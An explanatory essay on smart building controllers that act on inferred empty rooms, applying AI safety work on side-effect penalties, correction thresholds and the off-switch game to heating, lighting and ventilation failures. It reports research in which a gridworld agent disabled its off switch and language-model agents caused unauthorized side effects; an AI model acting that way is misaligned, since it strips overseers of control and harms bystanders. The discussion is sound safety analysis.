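An ordinary light switch cuts the current to the lamp, so it doesn't depend on a computer elsewhere. Minnechaug used a standard called DALI (digital addressable lighting interface), in which each light can have its own address and receive commands over control wires. In such a system, the power to the lights usually stays on, and a wall switch sends a command to turn them on or off. If that command has to pass through a central server, the switch won't work when the server is down.

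A circuit breaker can still cut the power, but one breaker often feeds many lights, so switching it off to darken an empty classroom might also darken rooms or corridors in use. This may be why district officials wrote in August 2022 that they had no "manageable means" of overriding the system, as quoted in *This Mass. high school’s lights have been stuck on* (2023).

The same letter described the default as a safety measure. If the lights had failed to off, pupils and staff could have been left in dark stairwells, windowless toilets or a workshop with machinery running. Neither the server nor any switch in the building could have turned the lights back on, so the district would probably have had to close much of the school until it found another way to light it. Leaving everything on let lessons continue for 18 months.

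The default caused some problems for the people inside. Teachers who wanted a darker classroom had to take bulbs out of the fixtures, and staff shut off breakers to some of the exterior lights, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Massachusetts School Unable to Turn Smart Lights off Due to Software Failure* (2023). These workarounds remove the protection that the default provides. If a teacher takes out a bulb to show a film, the next person who needs that light has to find the bulb and a ladder first.

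Taxpayers bore most of the cost. In February 2023, American School & University's *Lighting snafu at high school has cost Massachusetts district at least $100,000* (2023) put it at $100,000 or more. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General later put the extra electricity and repairs at up to $150,000. That is at most about $8,300 a month, or $1.20 per light. Keeping the school safely lit for a few days at that rate would have cost very little, but the repair took so long that the total became large.

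By 2021 the system was too old for the manufacturer to support, and Cooper Industries had bought Fifth Light. The school had to replace the server, the lighting control panel and other hardware. Supply problems delayed that work until October 2022, and the software upgrades took until February 2023. The inspector general advised districts to plan for such a failure, for example by having a manual override, their own access to the server and staff who could run the system without the vendor.

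At Minnechaug, a working override could have turned off the lights at night, when the school was empty, without harming anyone. In Colorado, every override would have put some demand back on a strained grid, so Xcel had a reason to refuse. But Xcel could have ended its lock at any time that afternoon, for everyone or for a single household. A customer who was ill from the heat would first have had to reach someone at the company with the authority to end the lock, and Nunley had not managed that in over a week.

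## What impact measures would and would not have caught

Most of the controllers described so far saved energy or reduced demand, as intended. The harm came from side effects that nobody had programmed them to avoid. AI safety researchers have worked on preventing such side effects for about a decade, mostly with imaginary robots and small simulated worlds. Some of the penalties they propose might have prevented part of the harm.

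*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot's reward depends only on the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but no designer can list everything in a room that a robot might damage. An objective that covers only one part of the environment gives no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause a large disruption for a tiny gain. The preheating calculation by Lu and colleagues had a mild form of this fault.

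The problem also affects current AI systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorized side effects in 15.2 percent of runs. Among runs that achieved the goal, the share was still 12.8 percent.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attributes side effects to a wrong objective and deals separately with accidents in which the objective is right but the system's beliefs are wrong. A false vacancy can involve either fault. A hotel thermostat that ignores comfort has the wrong objective. An office controller that counts discomfort only in occupied rooms may have a reasonable objective but a wrong belief about who is there. Researchers designed impact measures to address wrong objectives, so these measures have limited use against wrong beliefs.

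### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at every step:

reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The weight β sets how much the penalty matters. The baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had followed some default behavior, and d measures how far the current state is from it.

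To calculate d, the researchers first define R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

N is the number of steps that the policy takes to get from x to y. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes distant states count as less reachable. If no policy can ever reach y, its reachability is 0. The relative reachability penalty is then

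d = (1 ÷ |S|) × the sum, over every state s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

|S| is the number of possible states. The "max" means that only losses count, so a state that becomes easier to reach does not cancel out one that becomes harder to reach.

Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase permanently unreachable, but a cold bedroom can be reheated. Suppose a setback lets a bedroom cool from 21 °C to 15.6 °C, the winter setback in the Washington hotel. If the heating then warms it by an assumed 2 °C an hour, recovery takes 5.4 ÷ 2 = 2.7 hours. If γ is 1, the penalty for this setback is zero, because the room can eventually get back to 21 °C. With γ at 0.99 and six-minute steps, recovery takes 27 steps, and the reachability of 21 °C falls from 1 to 0.99^27, or 0.76. A designer who wants to penalize a cold night therefore has to set γ below 1.

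The tests used gridworlds, small simulated grids on which an agent moves one square at a time. In one, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. The agent with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer path and left the box where it could still be moved. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed because pushing the box in any direction was irreversible in some way. Every push therefore incurred the maximum penalty, and the agent had no reason to prefer the harmless one.

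In its exact form, the measure compares all pairs of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace the list of states with a set of other goals. The agent pays a penalty for changing how well it could pursue those goals if it switched to them:

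PENALTY(s, a) = the sum, over every auxiliary goal i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = the sum, over every auxiliary goal i, of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. R is the reward for the agent's actual task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the largest discounted reward the agent could still collect for auxiliary goal i after taking action a. Unlike Mozer's Q-values, which measured costs, these measure reward, so higher is better. Dividing by SCALE keeps the units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the result, and λ is the weight.

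The vertical bars mean that gains incur a penalty as well as losses. This is because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch to keep abilities it would otherwise have lost.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, in which an agent could trap a crate, bump into a person, disable its off switch, undo its own work or interfere with a process already under way. Using randomly generated auxiliary goals, an agent that planned with a perfect model of its world got the best outcome in all five. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off switch, because its penalty did not account for delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested the method in SafeLife, a set of larger and more chaotic simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. With a single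 random auxiliary goal, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

This is encouraging for building control, since it suggests designers need not foresee every harm. But a gridworld agent can observe where the crate is, whereas a thermostat often can't detect the person in bed.

### How the weight decides whether the room goes cold

Suppose the bedroom's controller has one auxiliary goal, to reach 21 °C quickly. The goal is worth 1 if the room is already at 21 °C, and each hour of waiting reduces its value by 10 percent. After a full setback, the room takes 2.7 hours to reach 21 °C, so the goal is worth 0.9^2.7 = 0.752. If "doing nothing" means leaving the heating on, then PENALTY is 1 − 0.752 = 0.248 and SCALE is 1.

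Suppose also that the setback saves 40 cents of energy over the night, and that the whole night counts as one decision. Keeping the room at 21 °C saves nothing and incurs no penalty, so it scores 0.

| Weight λ | Score for the setback | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 40 − 12.4 = 27.6 cents | Sets back |
| $1.00 | 40 − 24.8 = 15.2 cents | Sets back |
| $1.50 | 40 − 37.1 = 2.9 cents | Sets back |
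| $2.00 | 40 − 49.5 = −9.5 cents | Keeps the room at 21 °C |

The controller switches from the full setback to no setback at a weight of about $1.62. No weight makes it choose a moderate temperature, such as 19 °C, because each further hour of delay adds less to the penalty than the hour before. If the savings are proportional to the drop in temperature, letting the room cool to 19 °C saves 14.8 cents and has a penalty of 0.1. At a weight of $1.50, that option scores slightly below zero, while the full setback still scores 2.9 cents.

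*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns of this kind of jump. A common way to choose λ is to start high and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the range of good values may be so narrow that a single step goes from inaction to unsafe behavior. In the bedroom, lowering λ from $2.00 to $1.50 moves the controller from no setback to a full one. With an auxiliary goal in which discomfort rises with the square of the temperature gap, as in Mozer's heating controller, it could settle on a moderate setback instead.

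The right weight also changes with the weather. On a colder night, when the same setback saves 60 cents, a controller with λ at $2.00 would let the room go cold, though it kept the room warm on the milder night. If the cold also slowed recovery to 1 °C an hour, the penalty would rise to 0.434, or 87 cents, and the heating would stay on, but only if the controller's thermal model included the slower recovery.

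Giving an impact penalty too much weight can stop a controller from doing its task, so that a thermostat, for example, heats an empty house all winter. *RLVP* (2026) trained an agent on a penalty with no reward for the task, and task success fell to zero in every run.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid choosing a fixed weight. Their method, which extends attainable utility preservation to language-model agents, adjusts λ after each decision:

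new λ = λ + η × (harm − α)

Harm is a score from 0 to 1 for what just happened, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the violation rate stayed close to α.

This would work in the bedroom only if the controller detected the harm. If a woman sleeps badly in a cold room and never touches the thermostat, the controller records a harm of 0 and lowers λ, which would make another bad night more likely.

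### What counts as doing nothing

The calculation so far assumes that a passive controller leaves the heating on. Doing nothing is easy to define for a robot in a gridworld, but for a thermostat it could also mean leaving the equipment idle or following last week's schedule. Suppose the room would cool to 12 °C by morning with the equipment idle, and to 17 °C under last week's schedule. Each penalty below is PENALTY ÷ SCALE.

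| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Room by morning | Penalty for the setback | Penalty for staying at 21 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the heating on | 21 °C | 0.25 | 0 |
| Leave the equipment idle | 12 °C | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Follow last week's schedule | 17 °C | 0.07 | 0.23 |

With the idle baseline, keeping the sleeper warm carries almost three times the penalty of letting her get cold, because the measure counts any departure from a freezing house as an impact, even a welcome one. Raising λ makes this worse.

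Counting only losses removes the penalty for keeping the room warm. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) takes this approach by averaging only the negative changes. This seems right for a thermostat, which is unlikely to disable its own off switch. With the idle baseline, however, it also removes the penalty for the setback, because the setback temperature of 15.6 °C is warmer than the baseline's 12 °C, so the sleeper gets no protection.

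Last week's schedule is a reasonable baseline if last week went well. But if the controller sets the room back to 15.6 °C, that setback becomes part of the next week's baseline, so repeating it carries no penalty.

Researchers know about this weakness. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot carrying a heavy box can do damage by suddenly stopping. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is not a side effect when measured against that crash. Heating a house in winter is a continuous control task, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that designing a safe baseline for such tasks is an open problem that researchers have to solve before they can use impact measures for them.

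Handing control to a person gives a more promising baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy (2021) to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. For a thermostat, this could mean holding the temperature that someone last chose, which in the bedroom is 21 °C. This baseline would fail if someone turned the thermostat down before going on holiday and a house-sitter arrived the next day.

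Designers of an impact measure must also choose when the comparison begins. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the vase breaks there, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to reduce its penalty. Turner and colleagues' stepwise baseline prevents this by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment.

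But undoing an action's effects is sometimes useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and should close it before the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise penalty for opening the door already includes the broken vase, and the agent gets no credit for closing the door. Similarly, a thermostat that lets a house cool and warms it again before the family returns receives the full penalty for the cold evening it then prevents, so the penalty discourages the kind of setback that harms people least.

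### A penalty based on a mistaken belief

Even with a good baseline, the penalty has to account for effects on a person the controller has failed to detect. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects side effects that arise because an agent's model leaves something out. In one case from South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, apparently treating it as dust. The paper notes that a system can cause harm this way even when its users agree with its objective.

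The paper also notes that penalties based on a baseline or on auxiliary goals rely on the agent's description of the world, so they may not work where that description is incomplete. If the vacuum cleaner's model contains dust and furniture but no sleeping people, pulling someone's hair adds nothing to the penalty. The paper leaves open how an agent should avoid side effects that it can only partly observe.

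For the bedroom, much depends on whether the auxiliary goal refers to the room or to the people in it. The goal of reaching 21 °C quickly refers only to the room, so its penalty is 0.248 whether the controller has marked the room as occupied or empty. A false vacancy can't remove this penalty, which is an advantage over comfort penalties that apply only in occupied rooms.

But the energy saving and the penalty are the same with or without a sleeper, so the controller has no basis for treating the two situations differently. A weight of $2.00 keeps the sleeper warm but also heats every empty bedroom, while a weight of $1.00 saves energy in the empty rooms but leaves the sleeper cold. A designer who relied on this penalty alone would have to give up either protecting people or occupancy-based control.

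The other option is to penalize effects on people. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure only the acting agent's future abilities. The paper instead rewards an agent for the prospects of others. In one of its gridworlds, two agents need the same key. An agent that optimizes only its own score leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. The first agent returns the key if its reward puts even a small weight on the other's score. Returning it lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90.

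If the controller counts effects only on people it has detected, a missed sleeper counts for nothing. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do not require the agent to know who is present. They average over a probability distribution of possible people and interests:

value to others = the sum, over each possibility V, of P(V) × V(resulting state)

P(V) is the probability that V correctly describes someone's interests. The bedroom either has a sleeper in it, who loses 0.248 from the setback, or is empty, in which case nobody loses anything. If the designer values the sleeper's full access to warmth at $10, the expected harm is $2.48 times the probability that she is there. The controller then keeps the heating on when that probability exceeds about 16 percent and otherwise lowers it to save energy.

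This resolves the conflict between sleepers and empty rooms, but like Mozer's Neurothermostat, it depends on a sound probability. That would be hard to get at midnight from sensors like those in the Texas house, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed how to get a realistic distribution. As an alternative, they suggest planning for the worst case among all possibilities with a probability above zero. That would protect every sleeper, but the controller would almost never turn the heating down, because it can rarely rule out that someone is home.

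Recent evidence suggests that information about harm can be more useful than a penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favors for others that damaged the work of a team that was not there to object. In scenarios designed to tempt the agents, a penalty for such harm reduced the share of harmful favors from 43.9 to 24.1 percent. The agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5 percent instead of 77.5. Automatic reports that traced later errors to the code responsible reduced the harmful share further, to 20.7 percent, while the agents granted 87 percent of requests. The equivalent in a building would let the controller learn, after a setback, that someone had been there.

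### Sorting the earlier cases

None of these researchers tried an impact measure in a real building, so the sorting below is based on analysis rather than trials. It also assumes that each controller had an objective to which someone could add a penalty, but many had none. For example, a timer that turns off the lights after 20 minutes does not compare possible actions, so its owner would have to replace it with a different kind of controller before adding a penalty.

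| Case | Probable effect of an impact penalty | Simpler remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late start in the Dallas office model | Less harm, if peak demand is an auxiliary goal | Drop the late start in summer |
| Slow-warming hotel room in Washington | Less harm, through a smaller or rarer setback | A limit on recovery time |
| Locked thermostats in Colorado | Less harm, if it counts the residents' options | An opt-out or a maximum temperature |
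| Sleepers in the Texas house | None if it depends on detecting them; otherwise it also heats empty rooms | A minimum temperature |
| Sleeping guest whose companion goes out | The same as in Texas | A longer wait when two guests share a room |
| Harrogate toilet | Almost none | A sensor that covers the cubicles |
| Carbon dioxide sensor that reads low | None | Regular calibration |
| Formaldehyde in a nearly empty shop | None, unless the controller models it | A minimum airflow |
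| School lights in Massachusetts | None | A manual switch |

The Dallas case best suits an impact measure. The problem came from the objective rather than from a mistake about who was in the building. The objective covered the energy used at start-up but not the afternoon peak, which the late start made worse. A penalty for reducing the building's ability to keep its afternoon demand low would have counted against the late start. But once the engineers knew about the problem, changing the schedule was enough to fix it. A penalty would be more valuable for harms nobody has noticed yet, and the results with random auxiliary goals give some reason to think it could catch a few of them.

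In the Washington hotel, the penalty would be larger for rooms that take longer to recover. Under the bedroom formula, it is 0.15 for a room that needs 90 minutes and 0.03 for one that needs 15. The same weight could therefore prevent the setback in the slower room and allow it in the faster one. The San Diego thermostats achieved much the same result with their 12-minute rule, which a hotel manager can understand and check.

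The Colorado lock shows why it matters whose options the penalty preserves. Xcel could restore the air conditioning at any time, so a measure of the company's own abilities would have barely changed when 22,000 customers lost control of their thermostats. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) similarly distinguishes attainable utility preservation, which protects a single agent's options, from preserving a supervisor's ability to intervene. A penalty on the customers' lost options would have counted against the lock but might not have stopped it, because Xcel knew what it was taking away and judged that the grid needed the power more.

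In Harrogate, even a sophisticated lighting controller's impact measure would have assigned little penalty to turning off the lamp, because the controller could turn it back on within a second. The irreversible harm was to the guest's ankle, but the controller's model did not include the guest. The low carbon dioxide reading hides the harm in a similar way, since the controller compares one apparently well-ventilated room with another.

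Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a remedy for such gaps that doesn't change the agent's objective. In "environment shaping", a person makes small changes to the surroundings so that an agent with a limited model does less damage. An electrician could probably have made such a change in an afternoon by moving the Harrogate sensor to where it could detect people in the cubicles.

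## When to act on an inferred empty room, and how people can overrule it

Moving the Harrogate sensor would have fixed one fault. But no sensor is right every time, so a controller also needs a rule for when to act on what it infers.

Suppose a setback saves an amount S when the room is empty and costs H when someone is there. If p is the probability that someone is there, the expected gain from the setback is

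(1 − p) × S − p × H

This is positive only if

p < S ÷ (S + H)

With S at $0.30 and H at $5, the threshold is 0.30 ÷ 5.30, or about 6 percent. If a controller estimates a 90 percent chance that the room is empty, it should leave the heating on, because the 10 percent chance that the room is occupied is above the threshold.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a more general form of this threshold for software that sorts cases into two classes. It can be right to act as if the less likely possibility were true, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Standard learning methods are designed to maximize accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 50 percent. For a thermostat, that would be right only if a cold night cost the occupant no more than 30 cents.

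The setback saves 30 cents of energy whether or not anyone is there, so an H of $5 is $5.30 of discomfort minus those 30 cents. The threshold is therefore the energy saved divided by the discomfort. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent starting points. A designer who counted the 30 cents twice, as a gain from setting back and as a loss from not setting back, would raise the threshold to about 11 percent.

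### Who sets H

S is on the energy bill, but someone has to choose H. The Neurothermostat bases H on salary. By Mozer and colleagues' formula, eight hours at 5 °C below the setpoint cost someone who earns $28 an hour about $5.97, assuming a full day at that temperature would cost an hour's work. With 30 cents of energy at stake, the threshold is 5 percent. For someone who earns $7 an hour, the same eight hours cost $1.49 and the threshold rises to 20 percent. A child or a retired person has no salary, so a controller that applied the formula literally would give them no protection.

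The person who sets H may not be the one who gets cold. In a hotel, for example, the hotel keeps the 30 cents while the guest bears the discomfort. If one chilled guest in 20 complains, and each complaint costs the hotel $20, then H is $1 for the hotel. That gives a threshold of 23 percent, about four times the threshold based on the guest's H of $5.

A threshold based on a typical occupant would also be too high, because the cold harms a few people far more than most. Suppose a cold night costs most people $5, but one person in 50 the equivalent of $1,000 because of illness or frailty. The average cost is then $24.90, and the threshold falls to 1.2 percent. An installer could ask whether anyone in the home is very young, old or ill. In a hotel or a rented flat, where the occupants change, the owner would do better to assume that someone vulnerable may be there.

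### What a reading of "empty" is worth

The threshold applies to the probability after the controller has taken the sensor's reading into account. Bayes' rule gives that probability:

probability that someone is there = m × p ÷ (m × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p))

Here p is the probability before the reading, m is the false negative rate and f is the false positive rate. The table uses the false positive rate from the Texas house and, for midnight, that house's false negative rate of nearly 100 percent. The afternoon column assumes a false negative rate lower than the overall 47.4 percent, because the overall rate includes the nights.

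| | Midnight | Weekday afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the reading | 90 percent | 30 percent |
| False negative rate | 100 percent | 30 percent |
| False positive rate | 12.8 percent | 12.8 percent |
| Probability after a reading of "empty" | 91 percent | 13 percent |

At midnight, the reading slightly raises the probability that the house is occupied, because the sensor sometimes reports a person in an empty house but never detects a sleeping one. In the afternoon, the reading lowers that probability, but only to 13 percent, which is still above the 6 percent threshold.

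Waiting longer without detecting movement can help. If the probability that someone is home starts at 30 percent, the controller needs evidence about seven times as likely in an empty home as in an occupied one to reach the threshold. If it starts at 90 percent, the evidence must be 150 times as likely. Suppose, as in the hotel example, that an occupant makes a detectable movement every 20 minutes on average. The chance of detecting no movement in an occupied home falls below one in seven after about 40 minutes, and below one in 150 after about 100. Those would be reasonable timeouts for afternoon and night if the sensor covered the bed and never reported anyone in an empty home.

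If the sensor can't detect a sleeping person, no timeout is long enough, because a bedroom with someone asleep in it gives the same reading as an empty one. A sensible rule at night is to start a setback only on evidence that everyone has left, and not on a lack of detections. This rule needn't apply to a cooler night temperature that the residents chose, because that setting doesn't depend on anyone being out.

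The starting probability also matters when a detector moves to a new building. Suppose a detector trained in a home that is occupied half the time reports a 4 percent chance that someone is there. Elkan's formula for correcting such estimates raises that to 27 percent in a home that is occupied 90 percent of the time, so a reading that justified a setback in the first home doesn't justify one in the second. The formula assumes that people in both homes trigger the sensor equally often when they are in, which may not be true if one household includes a night worker who sleeps all day.

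### Defaults that limit the harm

A designer who can't trust the estimated probability that a room is empty can choose conservative defaults that limit the effects of a wrong estimate. These defaults prevent different problems and have different drawbacks.

| Default | What it prevents | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature limit in every room | Severe cold or heat | Any saving beyond the limit | Milder discomfort |
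| Minimum airflow in every room | Very stale air | Conditioning air for empty rooms | Rooms with unexpectedly many people |
| Small or gradual setback | Harm from short false vacancies | Much of the saving from short absences | Long false vacancies, if the setback keeps growing |
| Sensor failure counts as occupancy | Setbacks caused by known faults | Full service until someone makes the repair | Faults that look like an empty room |
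| Sensor test before any setback | Setbacks based on a badly placed sensor | Savings lost during the test | Later faults and people who keep still |

A temperature limit works best as a rule that the controller can't break to save energy. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* lists the ability to include such limits directly in the calculation as a strength of predictive control. But common versions of this method don't adapt by themselves when the building or its occupancy changes in ways the model leaves out. A separate thermostat that turns on the heat at the limit would guard against that failure.

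A small setback is worthwhile at a much higher probability of occupancy than a large one if energy savings rise in proportion to the setback and discomfort rises with the square of the gap, as in the Neurothermostat. The simple threshold doesn't show this advantage. The figures below are for an eight-hour setback and someone who earns $28 an hour.

| Setback | Energy saved | Discomfort if someone is there | Worthwhile below |
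|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | $0.06 | $0 | Any probability |
| 2 °C | $0.12 | $0.37 | 32 percent |
| 3 °C | $0.18 | $1.49 | 12 percent |
| 5 °C | $0.30 | $5.97 | 5 percent |

After the afternoon reading, with a 13 percent chance that someone is in the room, the controller could lower the temperature by 2 °C but not by 5 °C. It could lower it further as the silence continued.

Reducing a service gradually when a room seems empty is safer if the controller can restore it quickly. Johnson Controls' *CO2 DCV operation*, a manual page, describes a ventilation controller that lowers the minimum opening of its outdoor-air damper by 5 percent every 30 minutes when carbon dioxide is low, and raises it at the same rate when carbon dioxide is too high. Going from 20 to 50 percent therefore takes about three hours, which is long enough for a class to start and finish.

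According to Energy Code Ace's *SECTION 120.1*, California's 2016 rules let outdoor air fall below the required rate for up to 30 minutes at a time, provided that the average over each hour still meets it. In the earlier example of a classroom with 30 people, stopping the air for half an hour would raise carbon dioxide from 1,000 to about 2,400 parts per million. The system would then have to supply double the usual rate for the next half hour. If the controller wrongly inferred that the room was empty, the pupils would therefore get stuffy air for a while, but not all afternoon.

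The state's 2013 rules, as Energy Code Ace quotes them, also cover broken carbon dioxide sensors. When the system detects a failure, it must return outdoor air to the required minimum. A carbon dioxide sensor that reads zero is obviously broken, but a dead motion sensor is harder to detect because it gives the same output as a working one in an empty room. The controller could look for contradictions, such as someone using the thermostat while the sensor beside it detects nothing. As with New York's fail-safe for escape lighting, an alarm should accompany the default so that someone repairs the fault before it wastes much energy.

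A test before use can find faults that the controller can't detect. Nest's self-qualifying thermostat tested whether its sensor detected enough activity. Energy Code Ace's *NA7.5.5 Demand Control Ventilation (DCV) Systems Acceptance* explains California's acceptance test, which checks that the ventilation system changes the airflow in response to carbon dioxide. Johnson Controls' controller has a test mode, named after the state's code, that shortens its 30-minute steps to two minutes so a tester can see the damper respond without waiting for hours. The shortened test doesn't show how slowly the air will improve for a real class.

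### The price of caution

Cautious defaults can eliminate the savings that justified the system. In the federal buildings, for example, the two-hour rule prevented the software from using two of its main measures. If a controller acted only when it was nearly certain a room was empty, many owners would save nothing and might reasonably refuse to buy it.

Better sensing reduces the savings a cautious controller gives up. Suppose someone is home on 30 of 100 winter afternoons. The sensor from the Bayes example misses the occupant on 9 of those 30 and correctly reads about 61 of the other 70 as empty. Acting on every "empty" reading saves about $18 when the home is empty but does $45 of harm when someone is there, so a controller that follows the threshold doesn't act and forgoes the $18.

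If the sensor misses only 2 percent of occupied afternoons, the probability that someone is home after a reading of "empty" falls to 1 percent. The same threshold now permits the setback, which still saves about $18 and does only $3 of harm, so the owner recovers the savings without lowering H. In a small flat, a good enough sensor may cost more than it saves, and a 2 °C setback is an alternative. Based on the table of setbacks, it would yield a net gain of about $5 over the 100 afternoons, even with the poorer sensor.

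### What an override has to do

When the defaults fail, the people in the room need a way to correct the controller. The cases suggest five requirements.

The control has to be within reach of the person who needs it. The Harrogate guest had none in her cubicle. A phone or tablet can help. One participant in Yang and Newman's study woke up freezing and turned up the heat from a tablet beside the bed.

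People should be able to overrule the controller without a phone or an account, which a babysitter or a guest may not have. A dial on the wall works for everyone, provided that nobody can lock it remotely, as Xcel locked thermostats in Colorado.

The override should take effect immediately. A lamp can come on at once, but a heating system can only start to warm the room. Limiting how far the temperature drifts makes the override more useful because the room takes less time to warm up again.

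An override also has to last. Another participant told Yang and Newman that the Nest was "arrogant" because it did not keep to the temperature set for the evening. If the sensor has already missed someone, it will probably miss her again, so restarting the timeout after each correction would make her correct it repeatedly. But a permanent override wastes energy once she goes out, as the man in Arizona found after he switched off Auto-Away. A reasonable compromise is to hold her setting until there is good evidence that she has left and display when the hold will end.

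Correcting the controller should not cause people problems later. One man in the study found that his Nest had turned his early adjustments into a chaotic schedule. He erased it, then limited himself to three temperature changes a day to control what the thermostat learned. Another programmed his schedule by hand because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family's adjustments. When people limit their corrections, a design like Mozer's would treat their remaining discomfort as satisfaction.

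When someone overrides the controller after it has wrongly inferred that a room is empty, the override mainly shows that the room is occupied. The controller should record that the sensor missed someone, and should not treat the override as a request for the same temperature at the same time every day.

### Asking before the change

ThermoCoach moved the person's decision to before the setback. Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues (2016), in *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?*, describe how it worked:

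1. For six weeks, Bluetooth tags and motion sensors recorded when people were home.
2. The system estimated the probability that the home was occupied at each time of day.
3. It emailed the household its current schedule and three alternatives, with projected savings of 5, 7 and 10 percent and a note on how much comfort would change.
4. The household could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first or ignore the email.

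The researchers tested ThermoCoach in a 12-week trial in the summer of 2014. Every home received a Nest thermostat and Nest's monthly energy report. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, another used its automatic features, and a third programmed it by hand with ThermoCoach's suggestions. The third group saved 4.7 percent more energy than the manual group and 12.4 percent more than the automated one. If each percentage is a share of the comparison group's consumption, the automated group used about 9 percent more energy than the manual group.

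The sample was small and unusual. The researchers distributed more than 27,000 flyers and door hangers, and 36 households completed the interviews. In 25 of these, someone had a master's degree or a doctorate. Only 13 households received the suggestions, so a few unusual homes could have changed the result. However, the households' schedule changes support the result. Across the three groups, 15 homes had kept one temperature day and night. All six that received suggestions added setbacks, and none of the other nine did.

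Approval also let people use facts the sensors could not detect. One woman chose the most comfortable option because her husband was home all summer with an injury. Another rejected a warmer night setting because she was having hot flashes. A third refused a daytime setting of 87°F (31°C) because she kept rabbits, which the system did not count as occupants.

Approval worked less well when the person giving it had not foreseen the effects or was not the one who felt them. One man chose the most aggressive schedule, and his wife came home to a hot house. In another home, the schedule caused problems for the fish tank. Both households fixed the problem by revising their schedules. A third participant kept turning the thermostat down from 83°F (28°C) without realizing that she had approved that setting. She suggested that the system detect repeated overrides and propose a more comfortable setting.

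### Why a controller would accept correction

A simple thermostat obeys its dial because an engineer built it that way. AI researchers ask whether an agent that pursues a goal would have its own reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to benefit a person but doesn't know how much a planned action is worth to her. Call that value U. The robot has three choices:

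1. Act without giving her a chance to object, which yields U.
2. Announce the action and wait. She allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.
3. Switch itself off, which yields 0.

A rational person allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting therefore yields U when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so on average it is never worse than the other choices. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

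For a setback with a 5 percent chance that someone is in the room, acting at once yields 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 500 = 3.5 cents on average. Waiting would yield 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 cents if someone who knew whether the room was empty could always answer. The chance of correction is worth the difference, 25 cents, so the controller would gain nothing by disabling the switch.

The result holds only if the agent is already trying to serve the person, and building such an agent is a difficult open problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out. A controller that only minimizes energy gains nothing from asking, because every setback serves its goal.

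Whether waiting for a person is worthwhile also depends on how reliable that person is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. The more often a person chooses badly, the more uncertain the robot must be before waiting is worthwhile. But a designer can't make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then do little useful work. An occupancy controller so cautious that it never lets a room cool has the same problem.

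People and controllers can also know different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a helpful AI with private information sometimes does best by acting without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational. In one example, the AI knows which operating system version a piece of code works with, and the user knows which version she has. Always asking yields an average of 1 point, while running the low-risk code at once and asking only about the code that could crash her computer yields 1.75.

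A teacher knows that 30 children are in her classroom, but she may not know that the ventilation controller has measured carbon dioxide at 2,000 parts per million. If she turns down a noisy fan, that reading is a reason not to reduce the airflow as much as she asks. Setting a fixed minimum airflow is safer than programming the controller to override her in some cases.

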